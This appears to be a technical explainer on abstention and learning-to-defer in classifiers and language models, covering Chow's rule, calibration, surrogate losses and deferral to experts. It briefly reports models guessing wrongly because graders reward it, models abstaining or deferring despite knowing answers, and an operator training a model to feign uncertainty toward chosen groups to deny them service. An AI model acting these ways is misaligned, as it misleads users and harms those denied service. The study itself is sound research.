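# Honest Abstention in Models Trained to Decide When to Defer

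## What makes an abstention honest

In machine learning, abstention is the option of giving no answer to a case. A program that reads X-rays may return no verdict on a blurred film, and a chatbot may reply "I don't know". C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule for abstention in 1957, and the topic has since also been called rejection, selective prediction and classification with a reject option. In the simplest arrangement, an engineer trains a classifier and then picks a confidence level below which it gives no answer. Developers now often train the system to choose when to abstain as well as what to answer. Training then shapes the rejector, the part of the system that makes this choice, as much as it shapes the answers, and the rejector may stop tracking the system's real chance of being right. This matters because people respond to a missing answer by looking elsewhere, ordering another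 test, or concluding that the question is hard.

### Abstaining and deferring

A system that abstains leaves the case without an answer, while one that defers passes it to another decision-maker, such as a radiologist, whose answer then counts. The two acts look alike from outside, but abstaining makes sense when the system's own chance of being right is too low for the task. Deferring makes sense when the other decision-maker is more likely to be right, however high or low the system's own chance is.

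Suppose a program has a 0.6 chance of reading a rare kind of scan correctly, and the radiologist on duty has a 0.55 chance. If a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it, the program should keep the case. On a routine scan, the program's chance may be 0.90 and the radiologist's 0.97, so the program should defer even though it is quite confident. A good decision to defer therefore requires estimates of both the program's chance of being right and the expert's. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant penalty. Because the penalty for not answering is the same on every case, the program doesn't need to estimate the expert's chance and only has to compare its own with a fixed number.

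The word "abstention" has a wider meaning for language models. In *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey, Wen, Yao and colleagues define it as any refusal to answer a query and give three grounds for it: the query has no good answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would violate human values. Only the first two concern the chance of being right. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may know how, and neither its confidence nor its accuracy determines whether it should decline.

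### Chow's rule

How low is too low? The answer depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose λ points, and an abstention earn 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p · 1 − (1 − p) · λ.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The number on the right is Chow's threshold. If λ = 3, one error cancels three correct answers, and the threshold is 3/4. When the system has a 0.6 probability of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain even though it would be right more often than not. At a probability of 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

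When λ is zero, the expected score for answering is p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. A blind pick among four options scores 0.25 on average, while an honest "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call guessing a dominant strategy under such scoring. They work with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which give thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also show that a grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Answering then has the higher expected score exactly when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t recovers the penalty scheme, with λ = t/(1 − t). An earlier preprint from the same group, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025),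 proposes including in the question an instruction to answer only above a confidence of t, along with the matching penalty.

Chow's own version counts losses instead of points. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a fixed loss c. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p > 1 − c. For a classifier that chooses among several labels, p is the probability of the most likely label. The two versions agree when c = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a rejection loss of 0.25. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with c = 0.2 the classifier only has to determine whether the probability of its best label exceeds 0.8. Whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. A system can therefore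 abstain perfectly for one task even if its probabilities are only accurate near that task's threshold, but it will have trouble if the threshold changes.

The threshold for answering varies because the harm from an error depends on the task, not the system. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented load limit for an elevator. A system should not be equally willing to answer in both cases.

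An abstention policy is honest if the system abstains exactly when its best estimate of its chance of being right is below the threshold the task requires.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Researchers use two numbers to describe a system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

The table below shows 100 questions, sorted into groups by an invented model's stated confidence. The second and third columns describe each group alone. The remaining columns show the result if the model answers that group and every group above it, and abstains on the rest.

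| Stated confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Score with λ = 3 | Score with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 40% | 5% | 32 | 38 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 60% | 10% | 36 | 54 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 80% | 17.5% | 24 | 66 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 100% | 28% | −12 | 72 |

With a penalty of 3, answering only the 0.95 and 0.80 groups, which are the ones above the 0.75 threshold, gives the best score, 36. With no penalty, the score keeps rising through the last row, even though 14 of the 20 answers there are wrong.

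Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This model is perfectly calibrated. For example, it gets 12 right of the 20 questions to which it gives 0.60. Suppose instead that it overstated its confidence and gave the four groups 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The order of the questions would be unchanged, so an engineer who chose the cut-off by hand could still get every pair of coverage and selective risk in the table. But with a fixed threshold of 0.75, the model would now answer every question and score −12.

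Good calibration is not enough either. A model that gave a confidence of 0.72 to all 100 questions would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 72 of them right, but its scores would be useless for choosing which questions to answer. At a threshold of 0.75, it would abstain on every question. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank the questions it will get right above those it will get wrong. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, proves that the usual correction for miscalibration, which adjusts the confidence scores without changing their order, cannot fix a bad ranking.

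Some people who deploy such a system can't put a number on how bad an error is, but they can set the cut-off in other ways. They can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same form of rule is optimal for all of these goals, with only the cut-off changing: answer when the expected loss on the case is below the cut-off, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, toss a weighted coin when it is exactly at the cut-off. A buyer who demands a selective risk of at most 10% from the model in the table may be surprised that it still answers the 0.80 questions. Each of those answers has a 20% chance of error, but the surer answers bring the average down.

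### Sincerity and the two failures

A model's decision to answer or abstain can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to match the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, which is a failure of sincerity, or the estimate itself can be wrong, which is a failure of calibration. If the threshold for answering is 0.75 and the true chance is 0.6, a model that estimates 0.9 and answers is sincere but mistaken. A model that correctly estimates 0.6 but answers anyway, because training never penalized wrong answers, is well calibrated but insincere. The user sees the same bad answer in both cases, but better estimates would help only the first model, because the second already has a good estimate and does not act on it.

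Honest abstention requires sincerity and an estimate that makes full use of the information available to the system. It does not require much knowledge, so a weak model that abstains on nine questions in ten may be entirely honest.

To test whether an abstention is sincere, researchers have to measure the model's confidence separately from its choice to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first made OpenAI's GPT-4o answer every question and computed its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. It got 63.7% right. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. This time GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly,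 answered 13.4% incorrectly and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence from the first round predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, a threshold that nobody had given it.

A further experiment supports the view that a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates confident trials from unconfident ones, and they shifted the activity along that direction while the model ran. Abstentions fell from 66.5% at the strongest shift toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest shift toward high confidence. Most of this effect came from changes in the confidence the model assigned to the options, and a smaller part came from a change in how it turned confidence into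 a choice.

So language models do have something like an internal estimate, and it influences whether they abstain, but the choice doesn't follow the estimate closely. When GPT-4o could abstain, 69.1% of the answers it gave were right, not much above the 63.7% it got right without that option. Per 1,000 questions, the option to abstain removed 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones. The first-round confidence separated right from wrong answers well enough that a strict confidence cut-off should have done clearly better at the same coverage.

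Those figures show both ways an abstention policy can fail in practice. A model can answer without knowing, or it can abstain while knowing, where "knowing" means that its chance of being right is above the threshold. Answering without knowing is common and gets most of the attention. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty in the question, four leading models of the time all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

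Abstaining while knowing the answer is harder to see because it produces no error, and it can even improve the selective risk. The model in the table could lower its selective risk from 10% to 5% by refusing the 0.80 questions, 16 of which it would have got right. The loss can also be larger than the loss from answering when unsure. With λ = 3, answering a question known with probability 0.6 loses 0.6 points on average, while refusing one known with probability 0.95 forgoes 0.8.

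### What can bend the choice

Training is the most direct pressure. An engineer cannot minimize the true cost of errors and abstentions directly and so minimizes a smooth substitute, a surrogate loss, whose best solution may or may not reproduce Chow's rule. Even a well-chosen reward has a particular penalty built into it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a paper of October 2026, objects to rewards with fixed penalties on this ground:

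 they fix one attitude to risk, and the model cannot adapt its choice when a user needs a different one. To put the paper's point in numbers, a model that learned to abstain under a penalty of 1 has learned a threshold of 0.5, and it will answer too freely in a task that calls for 0.75.

Grading gradually favors models that guess. Developers choose among models and training methods by their scores on public tests, and models that guess score higher on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

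Rabanser shows that an operator can also train a model to report false uncertainty about chosen groups of people while keeping its overall accuracy high. The operator can then deny those people service and make the denial look like caution.

Workload can shift the threshold even when nobody acts in bad faith. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies systems limited by how fast people can process the cases left unanswered. The manager then fixes the coverage, and the threshold depends on the mix of cases instead of the penalty for an error. If the staff behind the model in the table can take only 20 cases in 100, the model must answer the 0.60 questions, and with λ = 3 the score drops from 36 to 24. If the manager has promised that people will see 60 in 100, the model must give up the 0.80 questions, and the score drops to 32. With staff for only 20 cases in 100,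 a harder batch would lower the threshold further, even though the penalty for a wrong answer would stay the same.

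## Training a classifier that may decline to answer

Chow's rule requires knowing the probability that the classifier's answer is correct, but an engineer starts with only labelled examples and must use them to build a system that answers some cases and declines others.

### The reject-option loss

Let h be the classifier and r the rejector, a function that assigns a number to each case x. The system answers when r(x) is positive and abstains otherwise. If y is the true label and c the loss for a rejection, the loss on one case is

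L(h, r, x, y) = I(h(x) ≠ y) · I(r(x) > 0) + c · I(r(x) ≤ 0),

where I(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. This is Chow's own version of the scoring, written as a formula. With c = 0, a system that rejects everything has a perfect record. With two labels and c at 1/2 or above, rejecting never pays, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

Choosing h and r to minimize the average loss over the examples is difficult because most classifiers learn through small adjustments, while this loss changes in jumps. A slight change to a parameter usually alters no answer and no rejection, so the average stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) describes even the problem of training only the rejector, with the classifier fixed, as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Engineers therefore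 minimize a surrogate loss, preferably a convex one, because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. They then need a proof of Bayes consistency, the guarantee that minimizing the surrogate over all possible functions also minimizes the true loss.

### A cut-off on the classifier's own score

The simpler of the two main designs uses the classifier's own score to decide when to abstain, without a separate rejector. In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) consider two labels, +1 and −1, and a classifier that gives each case a score f(x). The sign of the score is the answer, and its absolute value is the confidence. The system abstains when |f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a cut-off, so r(x) = |f(x)| − δ.

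Their surrogate depends on z = y · f(x), which is positive when the answer is right:

- φ(z) = 1 − az when z is below 0,
- φ(z) = 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1,
- φ(z) = 0 when z is 1 or more,

with a = (1 − c)/c. This is the double hinge loss. At c = 1/2 the slope a is 1, which gives the ordinary hinge loss of support vector machines, a standard family of classifiers. As rejection gets cheaper, the slope for wrong answers gets steeper. At c = 0.2 it is 4.

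To see why this slope works, suppose the label is +1 with probability η. For a score z between 0 and 1, the expected surrogate loss is

η(1 − z) + (1 − η)(1 + az) = 1 + z · (a(1 − η) − η).

The factor multiplying z is negative when η > a/(1 + a) = 1 − c, which is Chow's threshold, and the loss then falls as the score rises toward 1. With c = 0.2 and η = 0.9, the factor is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the best score is 1 and the system answers. With η = 0.7, it is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so the best score is 0 and the system abstains. The same argument for negative scores covers the other label. Bartlett and Wegkamp also prove that, with δ = 1/2, the system's excess loss over the best possible is at most 2c times its excess surrogate loss. A system that comes close to minimizing the surrogate therefore comes close to following Chow's rule.

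But the ideal score takes only the values −1, 0 and 1. Cases with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.99 both get a 1, so a user who later needs a threshold of 0.95 cannot use the score to tell them apart. Bartlett and Wegkamp say that the user should know the rejection cost in advance. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) proposes a related double hinge loss that focuses on estimating probabilities near Chow's two thresholds, c and 1 − c. It has the same limitation by design.

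Other surrogates leave the abstention cost c out of training. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a convex loss to be consistent in the two-label case, and the logistic loss meets it with a suitable cut-off. Its ideal score is the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), which determines the probability η. The same trained classifier can therefore be used with a cut-off of log 4 (about 1.39) for c = 0.2 or log 19 (about 2.94) for c = 0.05.

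### A separately trained rejector

A classifier's score can be a bad guide to its errors when the classifier is too simple for the task. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives an example on a line. The best classifier of the form "positive to the right of θ" has the score x − θ, but the cases worth rejecting are all those to the left of another point, η. A cut-off on |x − θ| can only reject a band around θ. The farther left a case worth rejecting lies, the more confident the classifier appears, so no cut-off rejects the right cases. A separate rejector, x − η, can reject exactly those cases.

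Cortes and colleagues therefore train h and r together, as two functions that may come from different families. One of their surrogates, the Max Hinge loss, is

max(1 + (r(x) − y · h(x))/2, c · (1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0).

The first term grows when the system accepts a case and gets it wrong, and the second grows when it rejects. The constants make the surrogate's minimum agree with Chow's rule. At c = 0.2, the ideal scores on a case worth answering are a classifier score of magnitude 2.6 and a rejector score of 0.6. These scores give a loss of 0 if the answer is right and 2.6 if it is wrong. On a case worth rejecting, the ideal scores are 0 and −0.96, and the loss is 0.52. These three losses are exactly 2.6 times the true losses of 0, 1 and 0.2. The Plus Hinge loss replaces the maximum with a sum and is a looser upper bound on the true loss.

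In their experiments, the separate rejector could improve notably on the best confidence-based method of the time. That advantage depends on the classifier h being too simple to represent the true probabilities. If h could represent them, a cut-off on its score would already be optimal. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) similarly concludes that, for systems that predict numbers, ignoring rejection while training the predictor does harm only when the available functions are not rich enough. Modern neural networks are very flexible, which weakens the case for a separate rejector, but finite data and imperfect training still keep them from matching the true probabilities.

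The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that joint training can exploit links between the predictor and the rejector, but that even a slight change in the penalty for rejections or errors requires retraining the full model.

### More than two labels

The natural extension of the joint losses from two labels to three or more fails because the probability of the likeliest label no longer determines the probabilities of the others. From 2019, it was an open question whether any Bayes-consistent loss existed for a separate rejector with more than two labels. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) answered that question.

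The natural extension multiplies an ordinary classification loss ℓ by a function that grows with r, then adds a rejection term that shrinks with r. When this combined loss is minimized, the rejector accepts a case if the lowest expected ℓ on it is below a fixed level. For this to match Chow's rule, the lowest expected ℓ must depend only on the chance of error. Mao and colleagues prove that without this property the guarantee doesn't hold for the surrogate.

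Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, has a lowest expected value that does not always rank cases by their chance of error. That value is the entropy of the label probabilities, which depends on how they are spread. Suppose that in one case a single label has probability 0.6 and eight others have 0.05 each, while in a second case two labels have 0.55 and 0.45. The entropy is about 1.50 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. With a threshold of c = 0.42, Chow's rule answers the first case, where the chance of error is 0.40, and rejects the second, where it is 0.45. A cut-off on entropy that rejects the second case must also reject the first, so a rejector trained with cross-entropy would abstain on a case it should answer.

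Mao and colleagues found three losses that do have the property. The easiest to describe is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Its expected value is lowest when the network assigns all its probability to the most likely label, and that minimum equals the chance that this label is wrong. But neural networks are hard to train on this loss.

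In their more practical solution, an engineer first trains the classifier with cross-entropy as usual and freezes it, then trains the rejector on the classifier's mistakes. With an exponential surrogate, the loss is e^r when the classifier is wrong, plus c · e^(−r) on every case. If the chance of error is q, the best rejector score is ½ · log(c/q), which is positive exactly when q is below c. Because q can be calculated from this ideal score, an engineer could in principle adapt the rejector to a new cost c by moving its cut-off.

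The table gives the average reject-option loss over three runs on each of three standard image datasets. SVHN contains house numbers, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain objects in 10 and 100 classes. For comparison, the table shows the better result from two rival methods that treat "reject" as one more label.

| Dataset | Best rival | Joint training, mean absolute error | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
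| SVHN | 1.61% | 2.22% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.62% | 3.64% | 3.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.40% | 14.99% | 9.23% |

The joint loss that settled the theoretical question performed worse than the two-stage method on every dataset, and much worse on two of them.

A system can also handle many labels without a separate rejector. Charoenphakdee and colleagues train one yes-or-no classifier per label and weight its errors so that, ideally, it accepts the label only when the label's probability exceeds 1 − c. The system abstains when no classifier accepts. When c is below 1/2, two labels cannot both have probabilities above 1 − c, so if two classifiers accept the same case, at least one is wrong. The system can then treat the case as ambiguous and abstain.

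### Training to a fixed coverage

Many users find it easier to name a coverage than a cost. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built a neural network that learns its answers and its abstentions for a chosen coverage κ. It has a prediction head, which gives the answer, and a selection head, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether the answer counts. Training minimizes

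selective risk + 32 · max(0, κ − coverage)².

The squared penalty keeps coverage from falling below the target. An auxiliary head must also predict every training case, including those the selection head rejects. Without it, the network would fit mainly a fraction of the examples before it had learned useful features.

Geifman and El-Yaniv explain the appeal with two students facing an exam of ten questions, one per topic, of which they must answer five. Alice studies the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten. Alice should do better, but she doesn't know the other five topics because of how she prepared. Similarly, an abstention by SelectiveNet may accurately reflect the trained network's chance of being right, even though ordinary training would have taught it to answer that case.

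On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's selective risk was 2.43% at 90% coverage, against 2.89% for an ordinary network with a cut-off on its softmax confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. At 70% coverage the figures were 0.32% and 0.42%. Before correction, a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the test images, and the ordinary network, with its cut-off chosen on the training images for the same target, answered only 60%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected the coverage by resetting the cut-off on fresh images, which needed no labels because coverage depends only on how many cases the network answers.

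Deep Gamblers, another method from 2019, adds an extra output to the network and treats classification as betting. The network divides a stake among the labels and a reserve. A share b on the true label and a reserve s return o · b + s, where o is the payoff, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. With two labels and o = 1.25, the best strategy is to keep the whole stake in reserve until the likelier label's probability passes 1/o = 0.8. At 0.9, the best bet is half the stake. The reserve serves as a confidence score, with a larger reserve meaning less confidence, and engineers rank the cases by it to reach the coverage they want.

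Researchers tested whether the learned selection mechanism helps a classifier decide when to abstain. They trained networks such as SelectiveNet as usual, then ignored the selection mechanism and ranked the cases by each network's classification scores. This ranking gave lower error than the learned selection at every coverage level on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation. They concluded that the earlier gains came from training a better classifier rather than from learning when to abstain.

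*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports more mixed results. On one of its datasets, at a target coverage of 90%, SelectiveNet's error rate was 7.1% using its own selection head and 6.8% using the same network's softmax confidence. At 85%, the rates were 5.9% and 6.0%. An ordinary network with a softmax cut-off had error rates of 6.4% at 90% coverage and 5.1% at 85%, and Deep Gamblers had 6.6% and 5.6%. Each figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, so none of these differences is decisive, but the learned head shows no advantage on this dataset.

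More recent work also favors methods that leave the classifier's design and loss unchanged. Rabanser's method saves copies of a network during training and abstains on cases where the copies' predictions disagree. It achieved state-of-the-art results in 2025.

### What a coverage target does to honesty

A system can lower its selective risk by refusing cases it would probably get right, as with the invented model's 0.80 questions. Only the coverage constraint limits this, so the best solution abstains on the full share that the target allows, however much the system knows.

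The table below uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's figures for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. At each step the network declines five more images in every hundred, and the third column gives the share of those five that it would have answered correctly. The last column gives the score per 100 images with an error penalty of 3, which puts Chow's threshold at 0.75.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Right among the images just given up | Score |
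|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | – | 72.8 |
| 95% | 4.55% | 51% | 77.7 |
| 90% | 2.89% | 66% | 79.6 |
| 85% | 1.78% | 78% | 78.9 |
| 80% | 1.05% | 87% | 76.6 |
| 75% | 0.63% | 93% | 73.1 |
| 70% | 0.42% | 96% | 68.8 |

As coverage falls to 90%, the network abstains on images it classifies too unreliably to answer. Below that, it starts abstaining on images it would usually get right. Its accuracy on the last images it drops to reach 70% coverage is 96%, and its score there is lower than if it had never abstained. SelectiveNet's lower selective risk at that coverage barely helps, raising the score to only 69.1.

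### Unequal gains across groups

An average can also hide who benefits from abstention. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the label. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

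Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only 50% of the examples instead of all of them raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, where the task is to identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more, and the classifier was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

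Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, accuracy is 84% without abstention and 96% if the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 1. In a group with an average margin of −0.25, the same rule lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises with abstention if it starts at 50% or more and falls otherwise.

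Groups whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall behind other groups when a classifier abstains. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. The classifier's confidence means something different for users in that group, so they can't rely on its answers as much as its average accuracy suggests.

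Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the classifier but not the abstention rule. Group distributionally robust optimization trains the network to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst, which brings the groups' accuracies closer together before any abstention. With these networks, abstaining more consistently raised the worst group's accuracy, at close to the rate of the hypothetical group-blind classifier, though small gaps remained on two datasets, including the X-rays. The method requires a group label for every training example, and a hospital may have no record of which patients had a tube when the X-ray was taken.

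## Training a classifier that may hand a case to an expert

The reject-option loss assigns the same penalty to every case the classifier declines. But if a radiologist reads each film that a program declines, the actual loss depends on whether she reads that film correctly. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, a setting that takes the expert's accuracy into account. Each training example consists of an input x, the true label y and the expert's answer m.

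### The deferral loss and the ideal rule

As before, let h be the classifier and r the rejector, with the system answering when r(x) is positive. The deferral loss on one case is

L(h, r, x, y, m) = I(h(x) ≠ y) · I(r(x) > 0) + (I(m ≠ y) + c(x)) · I(r(x) ≤ 0).

If the system answers, its loss is 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise. If it defers, its loss is a penalty c(x), possibly zero, for using the expert's time, plus 1 if the expert is wrong.

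Let p be the probability of the most likely label for an input, and let a be the probability that the expert is right on that input. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − a + c. The system should therefore defer when

a − c ≥ p.

Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right with probability 0.7. With no fee for deferring, answering loses 0.4 on average and deferring loses 0.3, so the system should defer. With a fee of 0.15, deferring loses 0.45, so the system should answer. It should also answer if there is no fee but the expert is right with probability only 0.5.

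The expert may have information that the program doesn't, such as the patient's history. The probability a is therefore an average over all cases in which the program receives the same input, and the program has to learn from examples where the expert's extra information helps.

### The surrogate with a "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the first Bayes-consistent surrogate for this problem with more than two labels. Their network has one score for each of the K labels, g₁ to g_K, and an extra score g⊥ for deferring. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The share of option k is

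s_k = exp(g_k) / (exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K) + exp(g⊥)).

The system defers when g⊥ is at least as large as every label's score, and otherwise it answers with the highest-scoring label. The loss on one training example is

−log s_y − I(m = y) · log s⊥.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards a large share for the true label. The second term appears only when the expert was right, and it rewards a large share for deferring. On those examples the two terms compete, because the shares must sum to 1. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and the network lowers the loss by taking share away from deferring and giving it to the true label.

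To find the best scores for a given input, take the average over the labels and expert answers that can occur with it. If η_k is the probability of label k, the expected loss is

−η₁ log s₁ − … − η_K log s_K − a log s⊥.

The label probabilities sum to 1, so the coefficients sum to 1 + a. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to g_k is (1 + a)s_k − η_k, and the derivative with respect to g⊥ is (1 + a)s⊥ − a. The loss is convex, so it is lowest where all the derivatives are zero, which gives

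s_k = η_k/(1 + a) and s⊥ = a/(1 + a).

All the shares have the same divisor, so deferring has the largest share exactly when a is larger than every label's probability. This is the ideal rule when there is no fee. The argument applies to each input separately, so a network that minimized this loss over all possible functions would follow the ideal rule on every input.

In the example, the divisor is 1.7. The labels get shares of 0.353, 0.176 and 0.059, and deferring gets 0.412, so the system defers. If the expert's chance is 0.5 instead, the divisor is 1.5, the top label gets 0.400 and deferring gets 0.333, so the system answers.

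Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version that can include a fee. It weights each option's log term by how far that option's cost is below the highest cost of any option on the same training example. With a fee of 0.15, the expected weights in the example are 0.645 for the top label and 0.595 for deferring, so the system correctly answers.

Mozannar and Sontag also let the engineer multiply the label term by a number α on the examples that the expert got right, but this breaks the guarantee. With α below 1, training puts less weight on classifying cases the expert can handle. Suppose α = 0.5, the expert has a 0.5 chance of being right whichever label is true, and the top label has probability 0.6. The label's weight falls to 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45, while deferring keeps a weight of 0.5, so the system defers even though the expert is less likely to be right than it is.

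Engineers may still prefer the adjusted loss. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who were perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. For every expert who knew between one and nine classes, α = 0.5 gave higher overall accuracy than the consistent setting, α = 1 (93.7% against 93.4% for an expert who knew five classes). An engineer who chooses α by overall accuracy may therefore choose a rule that defers too readily.

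### Estimating how reliable the expert is

A hospital may want to know the expert's chance of being right as well as the decision to defer. It needs that number to change the fee later without retraining, for example. At the ideal solution s⊥ = a/(1 + a), so one can recover the expert's chance as

a = s⊥/(1 − s⊥).

In the example, this gives 0.412/0.588 = 0.7. Because a is at most 1, the ideal s⊥ is never above 1/2. But softmax allows any share between 0 and 1. If an overconfident network gives deferring a share of 0.6, the implied chance is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

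Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and only by chance on the others. On 39.4% of the test images, the network's outputs implied a probability above 1 that the expert was right. Rounding those values down to 1 would imply that the expert cannot be wrong. The decision to defer may still be correct on these images, since a share above 1/2 for deferring is larger than any label's share, but the estimate of the expert's reliability is useless.

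Their alternative replaces the single softmax with K + 1 yes-or-no classifiers. One classifier per label estimates whether that label is correct, and the last estimates whether the expert is right. The loss adds log(1 + exp(−g)) for each score whose correct answer is yes and log(1 + exp(g)) for each whose correct answer is no. Each score appears only in its own term, so at the minimum

1/(1 + exp(−g_k)) = η_k and 1/(1 + exp(−g⊥)) = a.

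In the example, the ideal scores for the labels are about 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20, and the ideal score for deferring is 0.85, which is again the largest. This one-vs-all loss is also Bayes-consistent, because a higher score always means a higher probability. Its estimate of the expert's chance of being correct always lies between 0 and 1. On the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between the estimated and actual reliability of the expert was 3.01%, compared with 7.58% for the softmax loss after rounding. However, the label probabilities come from separate classifiers and need not sum to 1.

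Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, proved that any symmetric loss, one that treats deferring as just another label, leads to an estimate of the expert's chance of being right that has no upper limit. They showed that the softmax function does not cause this problem. The label probabilities must sum to 1, but the expert's chance of being right can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever those probabilities are, so the loss has to treat deferring differently.

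Their repair keeps a softmax over the labels alone. Let t be the exponential of the top label's score, R the sum of the exponentials of the other labels' scores, and d the exponential of the defer score. The estimates are

t/(t + R) for the top label and d/(d + R) for the expert.

Both estimates lie between 0 and 1, and the expert's is higher exactly when d is greater than t, so choosing the highest score still gives the right decision. In the example, t = 0.6, R = 0.4 and d = 0.933 give estimates of 0.6 for the classifier and 0.7 for the expert. The training loss is the cross-entropy of the labels plus a logistic loss for whether the expert was right.

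Cao and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-100, with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the others. The last column gives the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual reliability.

| Loss | System error | Coverage | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 18.7% | 40.3% | 11.1% |
| One-vs-all | 19.6% | 70.4% | 7.3% |
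| Repaired softmax | 19.3% | 84.7% | 6.0% |

All three losses are Bayes-consistent, and the differences in system error are within the noise, but the system trained with the original softmax loss sends about 60 cases in 100 to the expert, while the one trained with the repaired loss sends about 15. The original loss therefore produced a system that handed over many cases it could have kept without losing accuracy, which is the deferral equivalent of abstaining despite knowing the answer. On a set of distorted photographs with answers from real people, the repaired loss gave the lowest error (12.6%) and the highest coverage (39.5%).

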